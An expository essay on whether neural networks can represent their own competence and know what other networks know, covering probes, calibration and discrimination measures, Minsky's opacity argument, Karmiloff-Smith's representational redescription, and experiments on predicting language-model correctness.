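# Whether neural networks can represent their own competence and describe what other networks know

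## What does it mean for a network to represent a competence?

Neural networks are computer programs that get their skills from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. The large networks behind today's chatbots can translate French, write software and prove theorems. A person who reads French usually knows that they can, has a rough idea how well, and acts on that idea when a contract arrives in French. A network can translate the same contract perfectly without containing any description of that skill or anything else that amounts to knowing it can translate French.

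Researchers study whether a network can represent what it is able to do, and whether one network can find out what another has learned and describe it. Philosophers and psychologists debated these questions around 1990, mostly from first principles. Researchers can now test them with language models by asking a model in English about its abilities and checking the reply against its actual performance. The results also matter in practice, because people who rely on a model want to know which of its answers to double-check.

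### A model that answers history questions

A network's *competence* is what it can reliably do, measured by its success rate on a stated kind of task. If a language model answers 70 out of 100 history questions correctly, its competence on questions like these is 70%. It may do very well on questions about Napoleon and badly on questions about the Hanseatic League.

The model's *weights* are the numbers that training fixed. They determine what the model computes from any question and stay the same from one question to the next. Its *activations* are the numbers it produces internally while processing one question, so they differ between a question about Napoleon and one about the Hanseatic League. Researchers usually regard the weights as encoding a network's knowledge, as the cognitive scientist Smolensky (1988) put it. He compared their role to that of the program in a conventional computer.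 On this view, the weights need not contain a record that the model is weak on the Hanseatic League. The weakness follows from the weights as a bridge's weak points follow from its shape.

*Fine-tuning* changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A developer could fine-tune the history model on Hanseatic questions to make it better at them, or on answers that include confidence figures, to teach it to include them. The second kind complicates the evidence, because a model that then reports on itself accurately may have gained that ability from the fine-tuning.

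A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. To build one for the history model, the researcher runs the model on a few thousand questions, saves the activations for each, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the classifier to predict the mark from the activations. If the classifier predicts well on new questions, the activations carry information about whether the model will succeed. This follows because the classifier's only input is the activations, so any information it uses must be in them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains this inference with the example of a classifier for pictures of cats.

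### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose the probe works. People then tend to conclude that the model "knows what it knows", a phrase that can cover any of these claims:

- Information about the model's competence is present in the network.
- The network can use that information or report it.
- The network has the information by *privileged access*, meaning that an equally informed outside observer could not match it.

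The probe supports only the claim that the information is present in the activations, which is a weak claim on its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows why using the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem that says processing an input cannot add information about a property that the input lacked. A network computes its activations from the input sentence, so they hold no more information about, say, the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. The same reasoning applies to the history model. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, then the question alone determines whether the answer will be right, and an observer with unlimited computing power and a copy of the model could work this out from the question. A good probe does show that the activations hold the information in a form that a small classifier can read, but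 it doesn't show whether anything in the network reads it.

To show that a network uses a piece of information, a researcher has to interfere with the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a way to remove the information about a property from the activations, leave the rest as intact as possible, and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If the history model still hedges the same doubtful answers after the removal, its hedging did not depend on the information that the probe found. However, the paper's version removes only what a linear classifier can detect, and a network may encode several properties together, so that removing one damages another.

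Philosophers have built the same step into definitions of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. The 2025 paper keeps similar versions of the first two criteria but drops the third, on the grounds that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success in a particular domain. The possibility of error still seems important for self-knowledge, because a system may constantly use a *self-model* (an internal representation of its own abilities, tendencies or states that it can use) that is mistaken.

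A network's report about itself can be a *confabulation*, a fluent description of an internal state that does not exist or does not match it. For example, the history model might write that it is sure of a date because it remembers the page of a textbook, when no internal state corresponds to that claim.

### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave a well-known account of the gap between presence and use long before language models. In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), they concluded that what a trained network has learned is "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who quotes this line in *Learning and Labeling* (1993), illustrated the idea with the cuckoo. A newly hatched cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The chick's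 wiring embodies the evolutionary reason for this, which is plain to any biologist, but the chick doesn't understand it.

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", it had to produce "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or English, yet after training some internal units responded to nationality. Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, accept that the network is sensitive to nationality but argue that it knows nothing about nationality. What it has learned is part of the causal path from input to output and shows up only when the network performs its task. The network cannot use the distinction for anything else.

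Part of the reason is how networks store knowledge. A conventional system might store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and look it up when needed, which *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) counts as explicit knowledge. According to that paper, a network conforms to rules without consulting any. Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, says that a network merges knowledge with the process that uses it, so the knowledge can be accessed only by running the process. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith held that children go on to turn such knowledge into data they can manipulate, a step in Karmiloff-Smith's theory of how knowledge is re-described. McClelland, a pioneer of the networks they had in mind, still agreed in *Representational Redescription* (2021) that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge.

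The contrast can be overstated. Dennett himself warned that a pianist who has trained only the fingers will probably find an organ's pedals easier than a beginner does, so embedded skill transfers to some extent. The contrast also fits language models less well than it fitted Hinton's network, which could only output names of relatives. A language model produces text, which can be about the model itself. The old argument therefore does not rule out a language model putting its competence into words, though it does give a reason to ask what those words are based on.

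### Who else could have known?

Suppose the history model is asked about a minor Hanseatic treaty, replies that it will probably get the answer wrong, and then does. A stranger who read the question could have predicted this, since obscure treaties are hard for everyone. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore uses "self-modeling" in a purely behavioural sense. A model succeeds at it whenever its reports agree with what it does, whether through internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave.

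To show privileged access, the test must also include cases in which the model correctly predicts its own performance and an outsider does not. For example, if the training data included a monograph on that treaty, outsiders would expect the model to fail, while the model would correctly predict that it would succeed. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, state this condition as a requirement that the report depend on internal states beyond what the input alone provides.

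One outside observer might see only the question, while another might have studied thousands of the model's past answers and noticed its odd strength on that treaty. A model can have privileged access relative to the first but not the second, so a claim of privileged access means little unless the observer is specified. Singh and colleagues also cite a stricter standard from Siyuan Song and colleagues, under which the model must be more reliable than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less.

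In all these comparisons, the *target model* is the model under study. A *correctness predictor* is anything that estimates the probability that the target's answer is or will be right. It can be a probe, a second network or the target itself. An *explainer model* describes the target's internal states in words.

### First-order and second-order representation

Even privileged access need not require a model to represent itself in a demanding sense. The history model might compute its answer without outputting it, identify it as a date in the seventeenth century, and report "my answer will be a seventeenth-century date". An outsider who could not run the model could not use this method. Yet, as Singh and colleagues point out about this kind of self-simulation, the model has only computed an answer as it ordinarily would and reported a property of it.

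A *first-order* representation is about something in the world, such as a treaty, a date or a king. A *second-order* representation is about another representation in the same system. Singh and colleagues give the example "my answer was produced by guessing". They explain the difference using reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory; it might add 1 to a stored year. A reflective program can also obtain a description of those values, for instance that it holds a variable called "year" containing a whole number, and can act on that description. Language models constantly use their activations the way an ordinary program uses its values. It is an open question whether they also represent those activations, as a reflective program can with its values.

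Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, propose that a genuine meta-representation is about the process that turns an input into a first-order representation. They argue that "a representation of a representation" is too broad a definition, because each layer of a network transforms the output of the layer before it, so every layer past the first would qualify. They also doubt that a confidence estimate is enough, since a network can compute one simply from its output probabilities. If they are right, a model could give accurate confidence estimates for its answers without representing itself.

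Accurate reports do not establish that a network represents its own competence either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes a threshold. The rule could be highly reliable without monitoring anything in the sense that interests them. The history model might likewise contain a detector for rare names that makes "I am not sure" more likely. This detector might represent only something about the name, or it might represent the model's chance of being right. Tests on rare names the model handles well and famous names it gets wrong could help distinguish the two. Evidence that the signal also responds to other sources of failure, and that the model's hedging depends on it, would support the view that it represents the model's chance of being right. Singh and colleagues treat such evidence as strong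 but defeasible. They offer no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

### Calibration and discrimination

Success at predicting one's own answers is easier to measure, but two different qualities go under that name. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct, and likewise for every other level of confidence. In symbols, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

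$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

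*Discrimination* is the ability to tell answers that will be right from those that will be wrong. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5.

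Now suppose the history model, which is right on 70 of its 100 questions, gives every answer a confidence of 70%. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so calibration is perfect, with an ECE of zero. The 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 70 × 30 = 2,100 right-wrong pairs. Every pair is a tie and each counts as half, so the AUROC is 1,050 out of 2,100, or 0.5. The model's confidence matches its average accuracy exactly but doesn't help distinguish the questions it got right from those it got wrong.

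Two invented variants with the same 70 right answers show that the measures can vary independently. The table adds the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Both qualities affect this score, and lower is better.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
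| 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right; 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 95% on the 70 right answers, 90% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.305 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The last row is the reverse of the constant 70%, because its ranking is flawless but its figures are far too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that calibration and discrimination are logically independent. The last row is easier to correct, since anyone with a record of past answers can map 95% to "right" and 90% to "wrong". This kind of correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones when both are given 70%.

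Real models lie in between. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. To show what this means in practice, they simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

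A constant 70% is still useful, because a user learns to expect about 30 mistakes in 100. But a teacher with the mark sheet could supply the same figure, so it gives no evidence of privileged access. Zeng and colleagues account for this in their scoring by comparing each model with a "dummy predictor" that uses only the overall distribution of the model's behaviour. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answer in 5% of cases, both the model and the dummy can score 0.95 by always predicting "no change", and the model's self-modelling skill is then scored as zero.

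## Why were neural networks thought unable to do this?

In 1990, artificial intelligence researchers broadly belonged to two schools. One wrote programs that manipulated explicit statements and rules, and the other, the connectionists, trained neural networks. Minsky (1990), who had helped found the field, listed the weaknesses of both in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* and argued for systems that combine their methods. He thought the most serious weakness of networks was that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients, or weights, "is not accessible outside that net". He called this the Problem of Opacity.

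### The Problem of Opacity

Knowledge in a network is *distributed* when each item of it depends on many weights and each weight contributes to many items. The history model's knowledge of Napoleon, for example, might involve millions of weights that also contribute to its knowledge of the Hanseatic League. A *homogeneous* network consists of similar units throughout, with little structure that a designer has put in. Minsky's argument about such networks runs roughly as follows:

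1. A network's knowledge is in its weights, where no other system can get at it.
2. The more distributed the knowledge is, the harder it is for other systems to analyse it and reason about it.
3. Distributed knowledge has no separate parts to refer to. This makes it hard to work out what deserves the credit for a success, and hard to form new hypotheses from old ones.
4. Learning will therefore slow down, and the network will fail on problems beyond some degree of complexity, unless it can turn its knowledge into clear sub-concepts.

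A historian who gets a date wrong can often identify the mistaken belief behind it, perhaps that a treaty came after a certain war, and replace that belief. On this argument, the history model has no separate belief to replace, so any change that corrects the date also disturbs other knowledge stored in the model.

Minsky expected the loss to matter most in reasoning, because solving a hard problem usually depends on finding a good analogy, and analogies need concepts of intermediate size. One of his examples comes from logic. Take four statements, A, B, C and D, and write "AB" for "A and B" and "∨" for "or":

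$$A \vee B \vee C \vee D$$
$$AB \vee AC \vee AD \vee BC \vee BD \vee CD$$
$$ABC \vee ABD \vee ACD \vee BCD$$

The formulas mean, respectively, that at least one, at least two and at least three of the four statements are true, though they look quite different. He rewrote them as S(1), S(2) and S(3), which makes the pattern obvious and the next formula easy to guess. The long versions contain the same information, but no part of them represents the number of true statements.

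Minsky saw self-description as missing from the other school's programs as well as from networks. Many of that school's researchers wrote their programs' knowledge in first-order logic, which describes things, their properties and their relations, but does not allow a property to have properties of its own. A program might contain the rule that ports on the same sea trade with each other, but it could not add that the rule is good for guessing trade partners and poor for guessing alliances. Minsky complained that such systems cannot describe what their own knowledge is for. A programmer can get round the restriction by naming each rule and writing further rules about the names, so his complaint is fairer to the usual practice of the time than to first-order logic itself.

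### Does the argument hold?

Taken literally, the claim that nothing outside a network can access its knowledge is false, since any program with a copy of the network can read every weight. Minsky allowed that an outside system could in principle model a network accurately by testing hypotheses about its internal structure. He must have meant that no other system can get the knowledge in a form it can use. Whether that is true is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on which system does the reading. The connectionist Kim Plunkett made a similar point in 1993, according to Brook (1998), in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*: a representation that is implicit in one network may be explicit to another, even if the experimenter cannot interpret it. A single system that could turn another's weights or activations into a correct and usable description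 would refute the general claim. Researchers have since built tools that attempt this with activations.

The words "outside that net" also limit the claim. Minsky pictured the mind as a society of many small networks, so most self-knowledge would have to pass from one network to another. A language model is a single network with many layers, whose later layers receive the activations of earlier ones. His premise does not rule out a later layer detecting signs that an earlier one has failed to recognise a name. But the later layers do not receive the earlier layers' weights, so they can use only the information present in the activations.

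Whether distributed knowledge is harder to analyse, and by how much, depends on the method of analysis. It is surely harder for someone who inspects a network one unit at a time. But a probe can combine thousands of activations in one weighted sum, so it may read a property spread across all of them about as easily as one that sits in a single unit. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same task with more and less distributed representations and applying the same tools to each. If the tools recovered as much from both, distributed knowledge would be no harder to analyse with those tools. Even if it is harder, the analysis may only require more resources.

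The step about credit uses the word in a way that needs separating into two senses. Connectionists in the 1980s already had a method, *backpropagation*, that works out how much each weight contributed to an error. The calculation is easiest to see with one unit that has two weights, where $y$ is the output, $t$ the correct answer and $E$ the error:

$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}(t-y)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = -(t-y)\,x_i.$$

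Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, and the correct answer is 1. The output is 0.8, and the two derivatives are −0.2 and −0.6, so training raises the second weight three times as much as the first. Backpropagation extends this calculation to every layer of a network. For small changes in the weights, it assigns credit exactly, without any description of what each weight is for.

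Minsky presumably meant the kind of credit a historian gives, which goes to an idea. Backpropagation does not assign this kind of credit. But his conclusion follows only if a learner cannot make progress on hard problems without knowing which of its ideas worked. His remark about hypotheses has the same gap. A learner that revises its hypotheses by reasoning about them must first formulate them, but a network in training just changes its weights a little at a time. Whether a network can learn to solve hard problems through such changes is an empirical question, which logic alone could not have settled in 1990.

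Fodor and Pylyshyn had also argued, in 1988, that connectionist models were missing parts. They argued that thoughts have components that combine according to rules, which is why anyone who can think that Lübeck attacked Denmark can also think that Denmark attacked Lübeck. In their view, connectionist models had no such level of representation. Their objection concerns the form of a network's internal representations, while Minsky's concerns whether anything outside the network can access them. A network could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement and still be opaque to everything outside it. According to Brook's summary, Andy Clark replied to them that systematic behaviour does not require systematic machinery.

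### What larger networks refute

The networks behind today's chatbots are far larger than those of 1990. They mostly repeat one layer design many times, and their designers don't give them a separate module for grammar or planning. Minsky thought that networks could not in general parse the nested phrases of ordinary language. He also wrote that making a trained network do something else would usually require changing all its weights. A language model handles nested phrases well, and its user can switch it from translation to programming by typing a different request, without changing the weights. As developers made these networks larger and trained them on more data, they kept getting better, including at mathematics and other work that requires long chains of reasoning. If the essay predicted that homogeneous networks would stall well short of such problems, that prediction failed.

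The essay's prediction was more cautious. It did not specify the size at which networks would stall, and it allowed that this size might be "quite large enough for our purposes". Success at any finite size therefore can't refute the prediction, since larger networks could still stall. The essay also exempted networks that turn their knowledge into clear sub-concepts. Large networks may do this, as Hinton's small family-tree network did with nationality.

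The success of large networks has two possible explanations. Training may produce the sub-concepts that Minsky thought necessary, which would mean he was wrong only to doubt that a homogeneous network could develop them. Or networks may solve hard problems without such sub-concepts, which would mean they aren't necessary. A better test than scale alone would be to look for sub-concepts inside a large network, remove them, and check whether performance falls more on hard problems than on easy ones.

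A defender of the essay could add that many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Minsky held that thinking requires somewhere to store partial results, and the written words store them in parts that the model can refer back to. In this respect, these models resemble the combination of networks and symbols that he recommended. But the same homogeneous network writes and reads the words, and it learned to do both through training. This fits his view that reasoning needs symbols better than his view that it needs a special architecture.

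None of this addresses opacity itself. Developers have built very capable networks while being unable to read most of what the weights encode. Their success shows that a network can be opaque to others and still learn well, but not whether another system, or the network itself, can find out what the network knows.

### Modelling a network from outside

Minsky suspected that opacity was so hard to overcome that even brains had mostly evolved ways around it. He proposed that some of the brain's subsystems learn to model what others do. They may get a little information through direct channels to the others, but they mostly work "behavioristically", generalising from outward behaviour as a scientist would. The resulting models can be crude or even wrong, as long as they are useful often enough.

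He preferred a crude model to an exact one because an exact model of a network would repeat the network and be just as hard to reason about. A subsystem that manages many others gains more from a short summary in concepts it already has. This idea fits his layered designs for whole minds.

This proposal matters for knowledge of competence because a record of successes and failures is direct evidence of what a network can do. A second network could learn from the history model's questions and marks that the model is weak on the Hanseatic League, without reading its weights. Others may therefore be able to learn what an opaque network can do even if they can't tell how it does it.

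The proposal also suggests that privileged access should be rare. If one part of a system learns about another mainly by watching it, an outsider who has watched for as long should know about as much. Minsky accepted this for people, and wrote that the apparent insights of self-examination "are genuine only infrequently". If a language model regularly predicted its own behavior better than an observer that had studied the same record, its self-knowledge would have to come from something besides watching.

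However, an observer can learn little from a network's record about kinds of task the network has never tried. The observer can also miss a pattern for which it has no concept. For example, if it sorts the history questions only by topic, it will not notice that the network fails whenever a date is in Roman numerals. And knowing that a network has a skill does not allow another system to take that skill apart and use the pieces elsewhere, as Karmiloff-Smith thought children learn to do with their own skills.

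### Redescribing what one already knows

Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, uses the term *representational redescription* for the process by which information in a mind gradually becomes explicit knowledge that the mind can use. One of her examples, as Brook retells it, is learning a piano piece. A beginner who has just mastered the piece can play it through, perhaps louder or softer, but can do little else with it. Later, the pianist can start from any bar, change the emphasis and improvise.

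Her theory has four levels. At level I (implicit), the knowledge exists only inside a procedure. At E1, its components become available for other uses, but the learner is not conscious of them. At E2, the learner is conscious of them, and at E3 can also put them into words. Young children who have learned to count small sets illustrate level I. When shown an identical display, they count the whole set again. They can carry out the procedure, but they have not picked out the last number as the answer to "how many?".

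Redescription can make performance worse for a time. In a 1975 experiment by Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder, children had to balance blocks, some of which contained hidden weights. Four-year-olds and eight-year-olds could balance all of them, but children between those ages rejected some as impossible to balance. In Brook's account, the youngest children treated each block as a new problem and relied on what they saw and felt, while those in the middle had begun to follow a theory and kept to it even when a block didn't fit it. A four-year-old and an eight-year-old could get the same score using quite different knowledge, so a success rate cannot show whether a learner has redescribed a skill.

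Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, argued that the networks of their day reached level I and stopped. In a passage that McClelland quotes, they wrote that a child's redescription starts where a network's learning ends. Training reduces a network's errors, and once few errors remain, nothing prompts the network to revisit what it has learned. Brook draws four requirements for a better model from their work. The model should treat its own representations as objects to manipulate, do so without prompting from further training examples, keep the original network, and form new structured representations that other processes can use.

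Meeting these requirements takes much more than knowledge of competence. A system could meet none of them and still predict its successes and failures perfectly from its record. Conversely, a child at level E1 has redescribed part of a skill but cannot yet say anything about it.

### How connectionists and others replied

In 1987, McClelland presented a network that learned to judge which side of a balance scale would go down, passing through stages much like children's. Karmiloff-Smith told him afterwards that he might have explained the implicit part of the problem but had left out redescription, which mattered more to her. He came to agree with her about standard networks, but others who replied disputed what was missing.

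Abrahamsen suggested that a child may need new ways of using old representations rather than new representations. She considered a child who is asked to draw a man that does not exist and leaves out a leg. On the redescription theory, the child has turned the drawing routine into explicit parts. In her alternative, the child already has a concept of a leg and uses it to find the right place in the routine. This requires fewer representations, but she admitted that such a general ability should improve many skills at about the same time, whereas the redescription theory holds that each skill develops on its own schedule. Carassa and Tirassa similarly argued that the theory is about how a system uses its knowledge, not how it represents it.

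The dispute affects what researchers should look for in a language model. If Abrahamsen is right, a model might reason about its skills using ordinary concepts it learned from text, such as "translation" or "medieval history", and a search for a special internal description of each skill would find nothing.

Dennett thought that the missing ingredient was language. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had treated language as a product of the ability to redescribe, but he proposed that this ability depends largely on language. A small child hears "Hot!" near the stove and repeats it without really understanding it. The word becomes a label that the child can recall away from the stove and compare with other labels, which lets the child think about it. He offered this as speculation. If it is correct, language models are better placed than the networks of 1993, because they learn an enormous number of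 labels. But a label for a skill helps a model know its own abilities only if the model connects the label with its own performance.

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith also proposed copying a trained network, pruning the least relevant units from the copy, and keeping the original for its original task. The smaller copy might be easier to manipulate. Abrahamsen doubted this because a simple network merges the steps of a procedure, and removing units would not obviously separate them again.

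Brook tried pruning on a task based on French articles. The word "un" can mean "a" or "one", and children who at first handle it correctly later make mistakes for a time before recovering. Pruning reproduced the mistakes but not the recovery, even when Brook added copying and new units to the method.

Brook's main experiments used cascade-correlation, a method that adds units to a network one at a time and freezes what each has learned about its inputs. A network that had learned to count then learned more quickly to give just the total, which looked like redescription. In a stricter test, the sequences followed the same rules but used different symbols, and the earlier training hindered the network. The gain in counting therefore probably came from a surface similarity between the two tasks. Brook concluded that cascade-correlation, as it stood, was not a model of redescription. The experiments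 covered only small networks and two methods, so they are weak evidence about what other networks could do.

McClelland describes a more successful attempt from 2020 by his former student Andrew Lampinen. One network translates a pattern of activations into the weights of a target network. The pattern describes the target's skill, and a network can transform it like any other pattern. Lampinen trained a network to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it. After practising on some games, it could do the same for others.

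This is a counterexample to the idea that networks can never manipulate what another network knows. However, it does not show how to read an ordinary trained network, because it starts with a description and produces the weights from it. McClelland also points out that children, on Karmiloff-Smith's theory, redescribe their skills spontaneously, whereas Lampinen decided what the network should transform and trained it to do so.

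## Do a network's internal states show whether it will succeed?

Minsky expected one system to learn what another can do mostly by watching it. Researchers with a copy of a language model can also read its activations as it processes a question, before it starts to answer. In many experiments, a simple classifier could use these activations to distinguish questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Researchers disagree about what the classifier detects. It could be whether the model has learned the particular fact, or only whether the question is hard.

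### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, defined two measures of self-evaluation and tested them on models from the AI company Anthropic. One of them, P(True), is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being right. The model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples they were reasonably calibrated, and answers the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

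A model can produce a good P(True) without any self-model, since it can check its own answer against what it has learned about the world, as it would check text from any other source. The models in this experiment had no explicit way to tell which text was their own.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. The researchers randomly sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then added a small output unit to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict the label. The label is based on whether an answer was correct, and a model can answer correctly without knowledge. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out to them that a model asked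 for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random.

When the largest model was trained only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, its P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. The AUROC was much lower for writing Python functions (0.69), solving the school-level word problems in GSM8K (0.62), and guessing the last word of a passage (0.61). Training on all of these tasks except GSM8K raised every score, and the GSM8K score rose to 0.75. Calibration transferred worse than discrimination, and on new tasks the trivia-trained model was mostly underconfident. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint, so it reflected more than the topic of the question.

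However, the model may have gained this ability from the fine-tuning. A probe avoids that problem because it leaves the network as it was.

### Building a correctness probe

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built their probes as follows:

1. For each question, save the activations at its last *token* (a word or piece of a word), before the model writes anything, and mark the later answer right or wrong.
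2. Average the saved activations over the questions it got right, and separately over those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is the "correctness direction".
3. Repeat this for different layers and keep the layer that separates right from wrong best.
4. Score new questions by how far their activations lie along the direction, first on held-out questions from the same dataset and then on other datasets without refitting.

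If $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ are the two averages, $\mu$ is the point halfway between them and $h$ is the activation vector for a new question, then

$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the averages are (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction from wrong to right is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the halfway point is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (4, 3) differs from the halfway point by (1.5, 0), so its score is (1.5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / 5 = 0.9. The score is positive, so the question is on the same side as the right answers.

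The researchers applied this method to six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, using TriviaQA for training. They compared the probe with the confidence each model stated in words and with a classifier given only a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
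|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the text classifier, which never saw the model's activations, beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good score on familiar questions is weak evidence of anything specific to the model. On the other factual datasets, the text classifier lost much of its accuracy and the probe usually kept more, so the probe had probably found something less tied to the style of trivia questions. Neither worked well on word problems.

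Some models occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that led to this reply had lower probe scores than those that led to ordinary wrong answers. Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction may therefore represent confidence. However, they counted these replies as wrong when they fitted the direction, which explains part of the pattern.

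### How much of the signal is in the question?

A probe on the history model could get a high AUROC by detecting whether a question is about Napoleon or the Hanseatic League. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of a probe's success comes from such patterns in the questions. They gave the questions to a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million weights, which contains very little world knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict when a different model, LLaMA-3-8B, would be right. The classifier reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets without access to LLaMA.

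They found several shortcuts that could explain this. Models do better in some subjects than others, and better on questions with two possible answers, where a guess is right half the time. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors. A probe can learn which kinds of question have this fault.

On ParaRel, a set of factual prompts, a probe on LLaMA's own activations scored 0.89 and the small encoder scored 0.83. When the researchers put different subjects in the training and test sets, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. So most of the original score came from subject matter, but the probe's lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

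Seo and colleagues treat this gap as an estimate of the model's self-awareness, which assumes that the contributions of the question and the model add up. The estimate may also be too high, because some of the gap may still be information about the question that a small encoder lacks, such as which names are obscure. Comparing the model with a better-informed observer is a stricter test. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that on ordinary test sets, probes on other language models often did about as well as probes on the model itself.

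### Transfer to new subjects

A probe that relies on shortcuts should fail on questions where those shortcuts don't work. In experiments from 2026, probes often scored much lower on new kinds of questions. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, read the activations of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, just before it answered. Probes trained on one set of medical questions scored 0.62 on that set and 0.56 on other medical sets. Probes for questions about a given passage scored 0.76 and 0.71. Training on several sets at once and keeping only 250 of the 2,560 activation values raised the scores on unseen sets to 0.69 for medical questions and 0.81 for passage questions. Probes trained on either type of question did no better than chance on the other.

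A probe can even do worse than chance on a new dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on TruthfulQA, which contrasts correct answers with popular misconceptions, scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another dataset, HaluEval, meaning they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The activations therefore separated right answers from wrong ones on both datasets, but along almost perpendicular directions. Training on several datasets together improved transfer considerably in all five instruction-tuned models tested.

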